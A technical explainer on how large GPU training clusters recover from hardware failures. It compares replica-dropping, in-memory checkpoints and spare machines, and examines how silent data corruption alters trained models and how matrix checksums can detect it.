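1. **Detecting the failure.** When a GPU dies, its counterparts in the other replicas wait for gradients that never arrive. After 60 seconds the all-reduce times out. The software retries if a partner or the network has failed, but shuts down its own process if the fault is local.

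2. **Dropping the member.** Nvidia's standard communication library fixes the list of members at the start, so removing one means reconnecting everybody. In Meta's all-reduce, the CPU manages the list and the connections while the GPU moves and adds the data. The surviving GPUs keep their weights in memory and form a smaller ring.

3. **Agreeing on the step.** The failure may have struck halfway through the exchange, so that some GPUs have the gradient total and others do not. The leader of each surviving replica asks all its GPUs whether they have finished. If they all have, they update their weights together. Otherwise they discard the gradients and repeat the step, so no replica ends up with weights from two different steps.

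4. **Carrying on.** Eleven replicas continue training. Meanwhile the twelfth gets a replacement machine, restarts, and does as much of its slow preparation as it can before reporting back.

5. **Copying the state.** At the start of each step, the leaders report their next step number through a shared service. Suppose the healthy replicas are about to train step 100. The returning replica copies the weights and optimizer state from the end of step 99 out of their memory while they train. The copying uses a separate network path and spreads the load over the healthy replicas.

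6. **Sending a zero gradient.** The returning replica has processed no data for step 100, so it contributes zeros to the all-reduce. The total is g₁ + g₂ + … + g₁₁ + 0, which is what the other replicas would have computed without it. It applies this total to its step-99 weights and arrives at the same step-100 weights as the others. From step 101 it trains normally.

In systems with several replicas, a returning replica normally has to redo the work it missed while the others move further ahead. The last step avoids this because the replica needs only the result of that work, which the all-reduce supplies. A replica that missed the end of a step during the original failure catches up in the same way.

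One broken GPU still leaves the other 8,191 in its replica idle. Smaller replicas would leave fewer idle, but each GPU would need more memory. To make room, Meta moved part of the optimizer's state into CPU memory.

### A failure every 18 minutes, or every 51?

Salpekar and colleagues report that their system cuts the stall from ten minutes to three and raises effective training time from 44% to 80%. The 80% comes from a calculation. In each 18-minute cycle, all 12 replicas train for eight minutes, nothing trains for three, and 11 replicas train for the remaining seven:

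(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%.

(The printed formula has 11/18 in place of 11/12, evidently a misprint, since it would give 68%.)

The three-minute stall is partly a projection. In the only full-scale test, the run stalled for about three minutes when the engineers killed a replica and for another 100 seconds when it returned. They traced 90 seconds of the first stall to two avoidable causes, a bug and a mechanism that smooths sudden changes in power demand. They fixed the bug and devised a remedy for the other delay, but had not yet repeated the test. If stalls lasted as long as they did in the test, effective training time would be 72%.

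The failure rate matters even more. The test cluster has 98,304 GPUs in 12,288 servers. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, it would have about 28 interruptions a day, or one every 51 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues call the 18-minute figure an estimate in one place and production data in another, and do not show how they obtained it.

They most likely used the failure rate from an older cluster. Kokolis and colleagues measured 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day on RSC-1, a Meta research cluster with 16,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs, an earlier generation of chip. At that rate, 12,288 servers would have about 80 failures a day, or one every 18 minutes. The match is close enough to be persuasive, though no one at Meta has confirmed this explanation in print. Meta's second research cluster had a rate of 2.34, almost the same as that of the newer 32,000-GPU run.

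The choice of rate changes the case for the system considerably:

| Response to a failure | One every 18 minutes | One every 51 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| All replicas stop for 10 minutes | 44% | 80% |
| One replica recovers, with stalls as measured | 72% | 90% |
| One replica recovers, with the projected 3-minute stall | 80% | 93% |

At the lower failure rate, the system is still worth having because it recovers 10 to 13 percentage points on a very expensive cluster, but ordinary restarts would be workable. The calculations also assume that failures never overlap. If failures arrive at random every 18 minutes on average, there is a 43% chance that another occurs during a ten-minute repair.

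Other estimates lie between the two. Erben and Erdil, whom *From Detection to Recovery* cites, put the interval at about 30 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. *MCCL* (2026) repeats an estimate for network links alone, in which the first of 100,000 links fails after about 26 minutes if each lasts five years on average. A network that spans several buildings may also fail in ways that smaller clusters do not. An operator planning a run of this size should work out the cost at both the highest and lowest of these rates.

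### Whether recovery changes the model

If a run loses one of its 12 replicas, each step uses one-twelfth less data, and the random error in the gradient grows by a factor of √(12/11), or about 4%. The failed replica later resumes at the batch where it stopped, so the run neither skips nor repeats any data but processes it in a different order. The final weights will therefore differ from those of a run without failures, which matters only if the model is worse.

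Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 256 GPUs. They trained mixture-of-experts models with three billion active weights on 500 billion tokens, and began shutting down replicas after the first 200 billion. In the harshest setting, they caused two failures per 11,000 steps, each removing three replicas for 4,000 steps. They tracked the training loss (the error in predicting the next token) and results on four outside evaluation sets covering coding, reasoning, mathematics and general text.

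The curves fluctuated after failures, more so when three replicas were missing, but then returned to the baseline. The researchers saw no distinguishable difference over the whole run. They also tried reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, when replicas were missing. Multiplying it by the square root of the share of replicas still working smoothed the fluctuations best. With 11 of 12 replicas working, this lowers the rate by about 4%.

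This is good evidence that a run can tolerate missing replicas, but the test differed from the intended use in its models and its pattern of failures. The full-scale models are dense and have several trillion weights, and Meta had the resources for only one short run at that size. At 20 seconds a step, a cluster of 98,304 GPUs would see between 70 and 200 failures in 11,000 steps, most lasting about 30 steps, so the experiment covered long absences better than frequent departures and returns. It did not test replicas that came back with damaged weights.

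An ordinary restart can change the model too if the checkpoint leaves something out. The run may repeat or skip batches if its position in the training data wasn't saved, and it will make different random choices if the state of the random-number generator is missing. Even a fully written checkpoint can mix data from two steps. *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a failure can leave some groups of GPUs one step ahead of others. Its system keeps two recent snapshots of the optimizer's state and returns every group to the latest step that all of them completed.

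An operator who may need to reproduce a run should also log which replicas contributed to each step. Without that log, the operator cannot reproduce the gradient totals, even with an exact copy of the code and data.

### Choosing a defence

Shortening a single timeout setting may be the easiest improvement. Aljbab and Barrak (2026), in *FAILBENCH*, compared eight recovery methods across seven ways of organising training. When they killed one worker without any protection, six of the eight configurations they tried halted, and the surviving workers took about 600 seconds to detect the failure. When they lowered the timeout from 600 seconds, the default in the PyTorch software they used, to 30 seconds, detection took 30 seconds. The timeout has to be set in the call that creates the group of workers, because changing the similarly named environment variable had no effect. But a timeout that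 is too short will kill healthy jobs that are merely slow.

Training can continue through some network faults without a restart. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library in Large-scale GPU Training Clusters* (2025) describes software that waits about ten seconds for a failed network port to recover, then switches to a spare path. On a production cluster of 24,000 GPUs, it reduced the GPU time lost to link failures by nearly 90%. Rerouting can leave a server with less bandwidth, though, and when servers exchange data in a ring, the slowest one limits the rest. In the simulations of *Don't Let a Few Network Failures Slow the Entire AllReduce* (2026), the all-reduce slowed by up to 57% under existing methods when a server lost up to half of its bandwidth. A new algorithm kept the slowdown to 2–6%.

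**Spare machines** shorten the wait for a replacement. The number needed is roughly the failure rate times the repair time. If 28 servers a day break down in a cluster of 12,288 and each repair takes two days, about 56 are out of service at any moment, or less than 0.5%. Small clusters need a larger share of spares. Lablup, for example, held back three of its 63 servers. Without spares, a large job may take machines from other tenants. On Meta's research clusters, one job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times, evicting other jobs 548 times.

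**In-memory checkpoints** reduce the work repeated after a failure. FFTrainer saves the state after every step by sending it to a neighbouring server's memory. This adds little overhead because it copies only what no other replica holds and the training network is idle most of the time. On 128 GPUs, FFTrainer slowed training by less than 3%.

Zhao and colleagues also cut recovery time to 29 seconds, from 994 with an earlier in-memory system called Gemini. Of the 965 seconds saved, 806 came from preparing the software on every machine in advance, which an operator could do without changing how the run saves its state. Detecting failures sooner saved 9 seconds, and faster reconnection and loading saved the other 150.

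Aljbab and Barrak's results are less favourable to saving in memory. In a small ring of eight older GPUs, saving to disk every 100 steps slowed training by 0.5%, while saving to a neighbour's memory at the same interval slowed it by 3.8%. Restoring from memory was faster by an estimated 0.14 seconds, so by their calculation saving to memory would finish the job sooner only if failures came every few seconds. With a larger model state, their in-memory version froze training in all three runs before they had injected any fault.

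The two studies disagree partly because they tested different things. Aljbab and Barrak had fast storage and at most 2.7 gigabytes of state per GPU, and their in-memory method made all the GPUs wait during each save. They observed recovery or continued training in only 10 of the 133 workable combinations and calculated the restore or reconfiguration times for the rest, so their slowdown measurements are more reliable than their recovery times. FFTrainer's approach looks more promising for a large cluster with congested storage, though nobody has tested it with real training on more than 128 GPUs.

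Replication keeps extra copies of the training state. In *FAILBENCH*, making two copies every 100 steps slowed training by 6.8%, while copying the whole state after every step made training nearly five times slower. When two workers failed at once, the ring of workers halted even with two copies of the state, because the test software could not form a new group from the remaining workers. Recovery needs both a good copy and a way to reconnect the machines that will use it.

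**Shrinking the job** meets that second need, and Meta's system is the large-scale example. In *FAILBENCH*, only "gossip" training reliably survived several worker failures. Each worker averages its weights with its neighbours and never waits for the whole group. After one worker failed, the run processed 18% more examples per second, but the loss fell no faster than before, so an operator who tracked only throughput would have wrongly concluded that the failure had improved training.

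For a run on a few hundred GPUs, short timeouts, prepared spares and ordinary disk checkpoints should be enough. At tens of thousands of GPUs, in-memory copies become attractive if restarts are already quick. Shrinking the job takes the most engineering, and it is most worthwhile when a full restart takes up a large part of the time between failures.

### What can still stop the whole run

Each of these systems depends on a coordinator to determine which machines are working. FFTrainer has one controller per job, which receives a signal from every server each second, assigns the training data and organises recovery. In a simulation of 32,768 workers, Zhao and colleagues found that the controller could process a round of signals in 19 milliseconds, which is fast enough to handle the load. However, they describe no procedure for replacing the controller if it fails.

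Meta's *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) likewise describes a global coordinator that detects faults and signals the replicas when to shrink or grow. In Salpekar and colleagues' version, the leaders agree through a consensus service. Such services normally run on several machines and act when a majority agree, so they can survive the loss of one. A faulty update to all those machines could still leave healthy replicas unable to agree on which of them take part in the next step. None of the experiments included the loss of a coordinator, which Aljbab and Barrak explicitly excluded. An operator should kill the coordinator during a trial run, preferably while a replica is rejoining, and check that training resumes from the right step.

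In-memory copies can also be lost. FFTrainer, for example, loses its latest backup if a server and the neighbour that holds its copy fail together. Zhao and colleagues put the chance of avoiding this at 99.5% over 12 hours on 2,000 servers, but they assume that servers fail independently. Two servers in one rack can lose power at once, so the backup belongs in a different fault domain, even if the data must travel further.

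A site-wide power failure erases every copy in memory, leaving only the permanent checkpoint store. FFTrainer writes a full checkpoint there infrequently, for example every 500 steps. In its tests, a model with 13 billion weights took 36 seconds a step, so such a failure could lose up to five hours of work. Meta's half-hourly checkpoints would limit the loss. Meta's system also records each GPU's position in the training data in one small shared file, which returning replicas read. If that file were lost or wrong, a replica could resume with the right weights but at the wrong point in the data.

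The checkpoint store must also handle every machine reading from it at once. On Lablup's cluster, a storage bottleneck appeared with 60 servers but not in tests with two to four. A fair test of the store is therefore to erase all the copies in memory and then restart the full job from permanent storage.

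## How hidden hardware errors change a trained model

A training run that restarts from its latest checkpoint keeps any damage that silent hardware errors have already done to the saved weights.

### Where wrong results come from

Most silent data corruption in AI clusters seems to come from defective chips. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) names three origins: manufacturing defects that factory tests miss, weak structures that fail early in a chip's working life, and wear. A worn transistor may still switch, but slightly late, so the next circuit reads the old value. Whether this happens depends on the voltage, the temperature and the numbers in the calculation, so a defective chip can give correct results nearly all the time. Cosmic radiation can also flip a bit in a healthy chip, but *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd,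 Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes such errors as comparatively rare on the ground. According to *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026), Google traced silent errors in its CPUs to manufacturing defects and found more of them than software engineers expect.

GPUs that pass tests before deployment can begin to make errors as they wear. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from the clusters of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Tests before deployment caught a quarter of them. Another quarter began to make errors within two months, a further 10% within six months, and the remaining 40% after about a year. Once errors had begun, they usually became more frequent. The supplier's analysis suggests that sustained heavy computation gradually changes the circuits' resistance.

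Memory error correction does not detect faulty arithmetic. It calculates a few extra bits from each piece of data, stores them with the data, and checks them when the chip reads the data back. The usual scheme repairs one flipped bit and detects two. If a faulty circuit multiplies 2 by 3 and gets 7, the memory calculates the extra bits for 7, and the later check confirms only that the value is still 7. On the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues examined, memory error counts, temperatures and clock speeds did not indicate a defect.

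Error correction can also miss memory errors. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a separate ByteDance study, reports a GPU whose memory flipped a single bit without triggering any correction.

The errors can be very rare. Lei and colleagues repeated one matrix multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU and estimated an error rate of two in a billion. The correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. This happened only when the inputs were in certain ranges. Among the GPUs Zheng and colleagues studied, the share of replays that produced a wrong result ranged from one in 100 million to 100%.

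### From one wrong product to the weights

A layer multiplies a matrix of weights W by an input x to get an output y = Wx. Each entry of y is a sum of many products, and a fault can occur in any of them. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) points out that later additions mask a fault in the running total, so the final error is often far smaller than one would expect from the flipped bit. Rounding may remove the remaining error. One of ByteDance's defective GPUs made errors smaller than 0.001, which can easily disappear in later operations.

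Some errors never reach the weights because they corrupt the program's bookkeeping instead. In one ByteDance job, a fault changed the count of tokens to be sent to each expert. The job then crashed at a correct line of code, with an error message about mismatched array sizes.

An error that survives in y passes to later layers, where further calculations may shrink it. Training then works backwards. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to y. From it the layer computes

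weight gradient = δxᵀ  and  input gradient = Wᵀδ.

Errors that arise before or during the gradient calculations spread much further than errors in the results. A fault in one entry of the weight gradient affects one weight, but a wrong entry in the layer's input, x, corrupts a whole column of the weight gradient. A wrong entry in the output gradient, δ, corrupts a row, and it also corrupts every value of the input gradient, which earlier layers use to compute their own gradients.

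The all-reduce averages gradients across replicas, so an error in one replica is divided by the number of replicas and spreads to all of them. Most runs then apply gradient clipping. If the gradient's norm (its overall size) exceeds a threshold, commonly 1, the software multiplies every entry by threshold/norm. Suppose the healthy gradient has norm 2 and one corrupted entry equals a million. With a threshold of 1, clipping divides every entry by about a million, which reduces the corrupted entry to about 1 and the norm of the healthy part to about 0.000002, so the run learns almost nothing from that batch. If the norm overflows to infinity, the scaling factor is zero. Altenbernd and colleagues show that the step then discards the work of every replica, and the optimizer updates the weights using only what it has stored from earlier gradients.

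That optimizer is usually a version of Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g  and  v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,

and changes the weight by the learning rate times m/√v. With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, one enormous corrupted g makes m about 0.1g and √v about 0.22g. The g cancels. However large the error, the weight moves by only about 0.45 learning rates in that step, and by about six in total as the averages decay. With β₂ = 0.999, the corresponding figures are about 3 and 32. A single bad gradient entry is therefore fairly harmless to its own weight. Adam gives much less protection when a fault recurs or corrupts many entries at once.

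A hardware fault can also corrupt the weight update itself. In one case at Meta, Salpekar and colleagues found that 32 consecutive weights out of 2 trillion, all in a single expert in one layer, had jumped by more than ten million. The engineers worked out which server had held those weights and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. If the run used Adam or a similar optimizer, a corrupted gradient could not have caused such a jump, so the fault probably affected the calculation of the update or the weights themselves.

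The number 32 may also be a clue. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, and Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* that simulated faults corrupt outputs in patterns that repeat within such groups. Salpekar and colleagues do not draw this connection or report how the damage affected the model's answers.

### How often it happens

Google expected silent data corruption to affect training "every week or two", according to *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models. Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, an average of one every nine days.

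Meta's later job on about 32,000 GPUs had 37 interruptions from numerical errors or silent corruption. This category includes NaN errors, so some of the 37 were not silent. The job's overall interruption rate implies that it ran for about 74 days, so these interruptions came every two days on average. The engineers traced all 37 to seven servers. A new faulty server turned up only every ten days or so, and each interrupted the run about five times before it was removed from the job.

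Lei and colleagues recorded 18 incidents on 13 GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance. That is one per 1.94 million GPU-hours. A job on 10,000 GPUs uses 240,000 GPU-hours a day, so it would have one incident about every eight days. The same conversion puts Meta's figures on a common scale:

| Training | Recorded events | On 10,000 GPUs, one every |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 run | 6 | 15 days |
| Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs | 37 | 6 days |
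| ByteDance's jobs | 18 | 8 days |

These rates are surprisingly close for companies that count differently. Google's newer figure is per training step. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that about 0.25% of the run's steps were repeated on suspicion of corruption, and that 6% of the repeats revealed a genuine hardware error, or about one confirmed bad step in 6,700. If each step took 20 seconds, as on Meta's largest cluster, a bad step would occur about every day and a half, though a single bad chip could account for several.

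All these counts of detected cases are best read as lower bounds. Only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused visible training failures, such as a NaN loss. An operator who waited for those signs would have recorded one incident every seven weeks on 10,000 GPUs instead of one every eight days. ByteDance's checks covered only part of the computation. Other methods revealed one more faulty GPU whose error fell outside that part, and Lei and colleagues say they cannot rule out further cases. *Sketching the Error* argues that the most damaging corruption goes uncounted, which is plausible but hard to test.

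The rate also depends on how an operator manages the machines. ByteDance found 13 incidents in the first half of the period and five in the second, after it had removed the GPUs that failed its checks.

### Training on machines that really were faulty

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each with a healthy server and ran identical training on both. Healthy servers produced results that were identical to the last bit, so any difference came from a hardware fault.

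Researchers first checked faulty servers' outputs for individual blocks of a 16-layer model with layers about as wide as those of Meta's Llama 3 8B. They corrected the outputs after each block so that errors could not build up. Three servers made no errors in this test. The worst got 2.9% of the values wrong in one type of calculation, while several others got fewer than one in 100 million wrong. Some wrong values differed from the right ones by factors of hundreds or more. But in a 32-layer model, the error in the whole gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the correct gradient's norm.

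Ma and colleagues then let the hardware errors accumulate during training. The loss curves of the faulty and healthy servers were nearly identical, but their weights drifted steadily apart. One faulty server's weights matched those of its healthy partner exactly until about step 450, then drifted away like the rest. Servers with very different error rates drifted at similar speeds. They infer that a hardware error merely sends training down a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface determines how fast the paths separate. If so, the distance between two sets of weights is a poor measure of the harm done by the errors.

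The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model with 7 billion weights on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On CosmosQA, a reading test, the model trained on the healthy server scored 90.8%, and most of those trained on faulty servers scored within a point of it. Training with a different random seed on healthy hardware changed 6.7% of the answers, and the hardware errors typically changed no more than that.

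The exception was one server, where the loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning and the finished model scored zero. The same server produced normal models on two other question sets, so a normal result on one job is weak evidence that a machine will work correctly on the next.

Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025), in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, followed up with 12 faulty servers and found conditions that increase the damage. With a modest learning rate, the worst final loss on a faulty server was 0.17% above the healthy server's. A rate ten times higher gave the healthy server its lowest loss, but training diverged on one faulty server and the final results were clearly worse on several. Raising β₂ from 0.95 to 0.999 at the modest learning rate increased the worst-case gap to 3.1%, which is consistent with the larger error that Adam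 lets through at that setting.

Faults did most of their damage during the warm-up, when the learning rate is still rising. When Pei and colleagues used the high learning rate but started from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000, the worst gap was only 0.05%.

A server that had made no errors with the standard model produced NaN values when training a model with wider layers. Skipping the steps with NaN values did not stop the run from diverging after 1,500 steps.

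In all these experiments, a single faulty server did the whole computation. In a large run, averaging gradients across many healthy replicas would dilute most of the faulty server's errors, so each error should have a smaller effect. However, the experiments lasted only thousands of steps, which may be too short to reveal slow damage.

### What injected faults add, and where the studies disagree

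Faulty servers are scarce, and researchers cannot choose where they err. Several groups have therefore altered numbers deliberately during training on healthy machines.

Tyagi and colleagues tried hardest to make the errors realistic. They simulated defects in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 GPU, collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output, and replayed them on one of 16 GPUs while training GPT-2 models with 124 and 355 million weights. They completed 7,664 runs. Depending on the model and number format, 57–76% of the runs ended with a perplexity (a measure of error in predicting the next token) within 1% of the healthy value, about the same variation as between healthy runs. Some of the rest crashed, and others finished with a worse model but without a NaN ("not a number") value that would have revealed the problem.

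The number format made a large difference. With the smaller model in an 8-bit format, 41.9% of runs crashed but only 0.5% finished with a changed perplexity. In the 16-bit format FP16, 16.7% crashed and 11.0% finished with a changed perplexity. Tyagi and colleagues rank the 8-bit format as the most resilient because its surviving runs vary least. Their ranking makes sense for model integrity because a crash is easy to notice, though an operator who cares mainly about uptime might rank the 8-bit format last.

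Altenbernd and colleagues flipped chosen bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications on one GPU, in models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale, had a measurable effect on the loss. They then picked two especially sensitive operations and injected a fault about every 100 steps, each lasting one to five steps. After 10,000 steps, the losses compared as follows:

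| Weights in the model | Healthy | With faults |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 |

The damaged models were about where a healthy run had been 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier, so each fault set training back 30 to 40 steps. These fault rates were meant as stress tests. In a shorter experiment with a fault in only one of every 1,000 steps, the loss was the same as in healthy runs.

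To find out which errors fade and which last, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in 1% of the training steps of two models, with 124 and 135 million weights. Attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the others, compares "queries" with "keys", turns the results into shares that add up to one, and uses the shares to mix "values". Faults in the values, or in the ordinary layers that follow attention, caused a large jump in loss that mostly faded. Faults in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at the time but left the largest difference at the end of training. After such a fault the shares still add up to one, so nothing looks abnormally large, but the model has learned from the wrong mixture of tokens.

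Xia and colleagues also saw lasting damage in larger models. They trained models with the Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B architectures from scratch, corrupting ten values about once per step for 814 steps. The final loss rose by only about 0.02, but the damaged models' most likely next token differed from the healthy models' in about 6–7% of positions. When they corrupted 100,000 values each time, training broke down completely.

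The studies disagree most about the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions. Altenbernd and colleagues found faults there nearly harmless and attributed almost all the damage to the backward pass. Tyagi and colleagues found that faults in the forward pass and the input gradient were among the most damaging, while faults in the weight gradient did little damage. Xia and colleagues found that the backward pass was vulnerable, but only certain parts of the forward pass were.

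The studies' designs probably explain much of this. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped one bit in selected instructions, whereas the other two groups corrupted blocks or large sets of finished values. Altenbernd and colleagues also used a single GPU, so their corrupted gradients were not averaged with correct ones from other GPUs. Tyagi and colleagues averaged gradients over 16 GPUs, and they attribute the mild effect of weight-gradient faults to this averaging and the optimizer's momentum.

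A second problem is that injected errors may not resemble real ones. In simulations by Tung and colleagues, about 51% of corrupted values became zero and only 1% became NaN or infinite. Fewer than 40% of the other bit-flip errors involved a single bit, and flips hit exponent bits least often. Xia and colleagues instead flip four random bits in a 16-bit bf16 number. Because eight of the 16 bits are exponent bits, these flips hit at least one exponent bit 96% of the time. Xia and colleagues' method therefore produces many more large errors than the simulated hardware does.

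The simulation also has limits, because it covered circuits stuck permanently at 0 or 1 but not circuits that run late, and the real GPUs at ByteDance and in Ma and colleagues' study did sometimes produce enormous errors.

Injecting errors deliberately is good for showing how an error spreads and which operations are fragile. It cannot show how often such errors happen in a real cluster, and results from small models trained briefly are weak evidence of how much damage errors would do to a model with a trillion weights.

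### When a normal loss curve hides a different model

Almost any silent error that reaches the weights can leave a model different from the one an error-free run would have produced, even when the loss curve looks normal. Ma and colleagues observed this in training runs whose weights diverged while their loss curves matched. In most of their cases, the difference was no more worrying than the effect of changing the random seed. The evidence points to three situations in which the difference is harmful.

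The damage may be too narrow to notice in the average loss. Suppose a fault raises the loss by one point, but only on a rare language that makes up 0.1% of the text. The average loss rises by 0.001. Repeated healthy runs of one of Xia and colleagues' models differed by up to 0.009 at the same step, so nobody would notice the rise. Damage to a single expert, as in Meta's case, could stay hidden in the same way if few tokens use that expert.

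The damage may also affect abilities that the loss measures poorly. Tyagi and colleagues gave some of their larger models two language tests. Models with near-normal perplexity, including models whose loss had never spiked, scored lower than healthy ones. This is the most direct evidence of hidden capability loss, but it comes from a GPT-2 model with 355 million weights, and the researchers did not compare the drop with the effect of a new random seed.

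The loss may also not have changed yet. Zheng and colleagues recorded the internal values of a model on defective GPUs and saw errors in them well before the loss changed. A checkpoint saved in that interval is already damaged, even though the loss looks normal.

A visible spike is an equally unreliable sign of a hardware error, because unstable training also causes spikes on healthy machines. ByteDance's engineers ran one job ten times from the same checkpoint. Six of the runs spiked, at different steps, and this inconsistency led the engineers to suspect the hardware rather than the code.

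There is no public evidence that silent data corruption has removed a capability from a released model or changed its safety behaviour. Meta found some corruption through model evaluations, so the effects during training were large enough to measure, but Salpekar and colleagues do not link these effects to any released model. None of the damage studies tested whether a model still refused dangerous requests or followed its developer's rules.

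The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring. To attribute a weakness in a finished model to hardware, a developer would need to compare it with an identical run on healthy machines, and few would pay to train a frontier model twice. The zero score in Ma and colleagues' study also came from an error late in fine-tuning, when few steps remained to correct it. Developers often do much of their safety training in such late, short stages, so an error there would have little time to fade, and a test of general ability might miss it.

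## Catching hidden errors and deciding how far to roll back

Operators lose the least when they find a faulty chip before it joins the cluster. But most of the chips that later corrupt training pass these initial tests, so operators also need checks that run during training and a way to trace the fault when something looks wrong.

### Before deployment

Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the 23 defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied at ByteDance, partly because many of the faults developed later. Operators therefore have to keep testing throughout a chip's life.

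Other faults are present from the start but appear only in certain calculations. Stress tests typically run large matrix multiplications in a loop, but a plain matrix multiplication produced the first detected error on only four of the 23 GPUs. On the rest, the first error came from attention, normalisation, the routing of tokens to experts and other operations. The four GPUs that failed at matrix multiplication still multiplied correctly in the two 16-bit formats on their matrix units. One failed only in 32-bit arithmetic on the general-purpose cores, and another only in 64-bit arithmetic, so both would have passed a test in the wrong format.

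Whether a test exposes a faulty GPU also depends on chance. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times on a faulty GPU, and one run went wrong. At that rate, three runs would have a 6% chance of exposing the fault, and a 95% chance would take about 150 runs. In *How-To Detect Silent Data Corruption in Distributed Training Jobs*, a guide for customers of the cloud provider Crusoe, Kambli recommends training a model on the suspect server two or three times and comparing the loss curves. This is a reasonable way to confirm a strong suspicion, but three matching curves would not show that the server is free of faults. Kambli warns that a clean result from Nvidia's standard diagnostic would not show this either. One GPU at ByteDance passed every offline test right after a reboot, then showed the same memory fault again a month later.

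Published detection rates for vendors' tests vary widely, even though all come from ByteDance. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, report 70% for Nvidia's extended diagnostic. Zheng and colleagues report 30% for hardware diagnostic tools, and Lei and colleagues found that thorough vendor tests caught two of eight faulty machines, or 25%. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpGuard*, describe 21 faulty machines that had all passed the vendors' checks before the job started.

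Much of the disagreement probably comes from which GPUs each group counted. Suppose a cluster has 100 faulty GPUs, a test catches 70 and the operator removes them. If the test always gave the same result for the same GPU, running it again would catch none of the remaining 30, even though it caught 70% of the original 100. Lei and colleagues explain their low figure this way, since their eight machines had passed strict stress tests before joining the cluster. The 70% is therefore a better guide to the share of faulty GPUs a first screening removes, and the 25% to the share the same test will find among those that remain.

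Replaying real training work is a more demanding test. Offline tests that ran production workloads found ten of the 23 defective GPUs. When a run produces NaN values and the standard tests find nothing, Wan and colleagues have every machine run one training step of a reference model with fixed weights and inputs. They remove any machine whose output is wrong by even one bit, though this test still covers only one set of inputs.

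### Checking a matrix multiplication with sums

During training there is no known correct answer to compare with, but arithmetic offers a partial substitute. Take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]].

Their product is C = AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]], and its rows add up to 41 and 93. There is a cheaper route to the same two numbers. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by that column gives

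1×11 + 2×15 = 41 and 3×11 + 4×15 = 93.

If a faulty circuit returns 51 instead of 50, the second row of C adds up to 94 and no longer matches.

A second sum can locate the wrong entry. *V-ABFT* (2026) describes a method in which the checker also adds up each row with weights that depend on position, such as 1, 2, 3. For the second row, the correct weighted sum is 1×43 + 2×50 = 143, while the faulty row gives 145. Dividing the weighted mismatch (2) by the plain mismatch (1) gives 2, so the error is in the second column. Subtracting the plain mismatch from that entry repairs it without repeating the multiplication.

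The check needs little arithmetic. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 4,096³ multiplications and additions, while the plain checksum takes about 3 × 4,096², less than 0.1% as many. The actual slowdown is larger because the chip must also move the data. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* lists one implementation that slows 32-bit multiplication by 8.89% on average.

Checksums can miss errors. Two errors in one row that cancel out, such as +1 and −1, leave the plain sum unchanged, and the method covers only matrix multiplication. When Ma and colleagues tried it on their 15 faulty servers, it flagged errors on only one. They attribute the misses to errors too small to distinguish from rounding. Altenbernd and colleagues suspect instead that the faults lay outside the matrix units, which would fit the variety of operations that failed at ByteDance.

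### How 16-bit rounding hides an error

Rounding makes the two routes give different results even on healthy hardware. In the 16-bit format bf16, numbers between 512 and 1,024 can only be multiples of 4. Suppose the correct entries in one row of C are 601.5, 701.5 and 801.5, which add up to 2,104.5. The chip stores them as 600, 700 and 800, so the stored row adds up to 2,100 and the mismatch is 4.5 without any fault. If a fault adds 3 to the first entry, the chip rounds 604.5 to 604 and the row adds up to 2,104. The mismatch shrinks to 0.5, which makes the faulty row look more accurate than the correct one.

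Modern matrix units multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running totals in 32 bits, and they round only when they write out the result. AEGIS, the detection system that Lei and colleagues built for ByteDance, adds up the rows before that rounding. In the example, the healthy row then gives 2,104.5 and no mismatch, while the faulty row gives 2,107.5 and a mismatch of 3. Real matrices leave a little rounding error even in 32 bits, but in tests with injected faults, errors had to be roughly 10,000 times larger for a checksum of the 16-bit results to catch them as reliably. In production, AEGIS's checksums located faults only when computed from the 32-bit totals.

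The checker still needs a threshold for how large a mismatch is suspicious. The textbook threshold is K × u, where K is the number of products in each sum and u is the format's relative rounding error. This threshold is valid only if K × u is at most 0.01. With K = 4,096, K × u is about 0.0005 in 32-bit floating point, but it is about 32 in bf16, which is far too large for the threshold to be valid.

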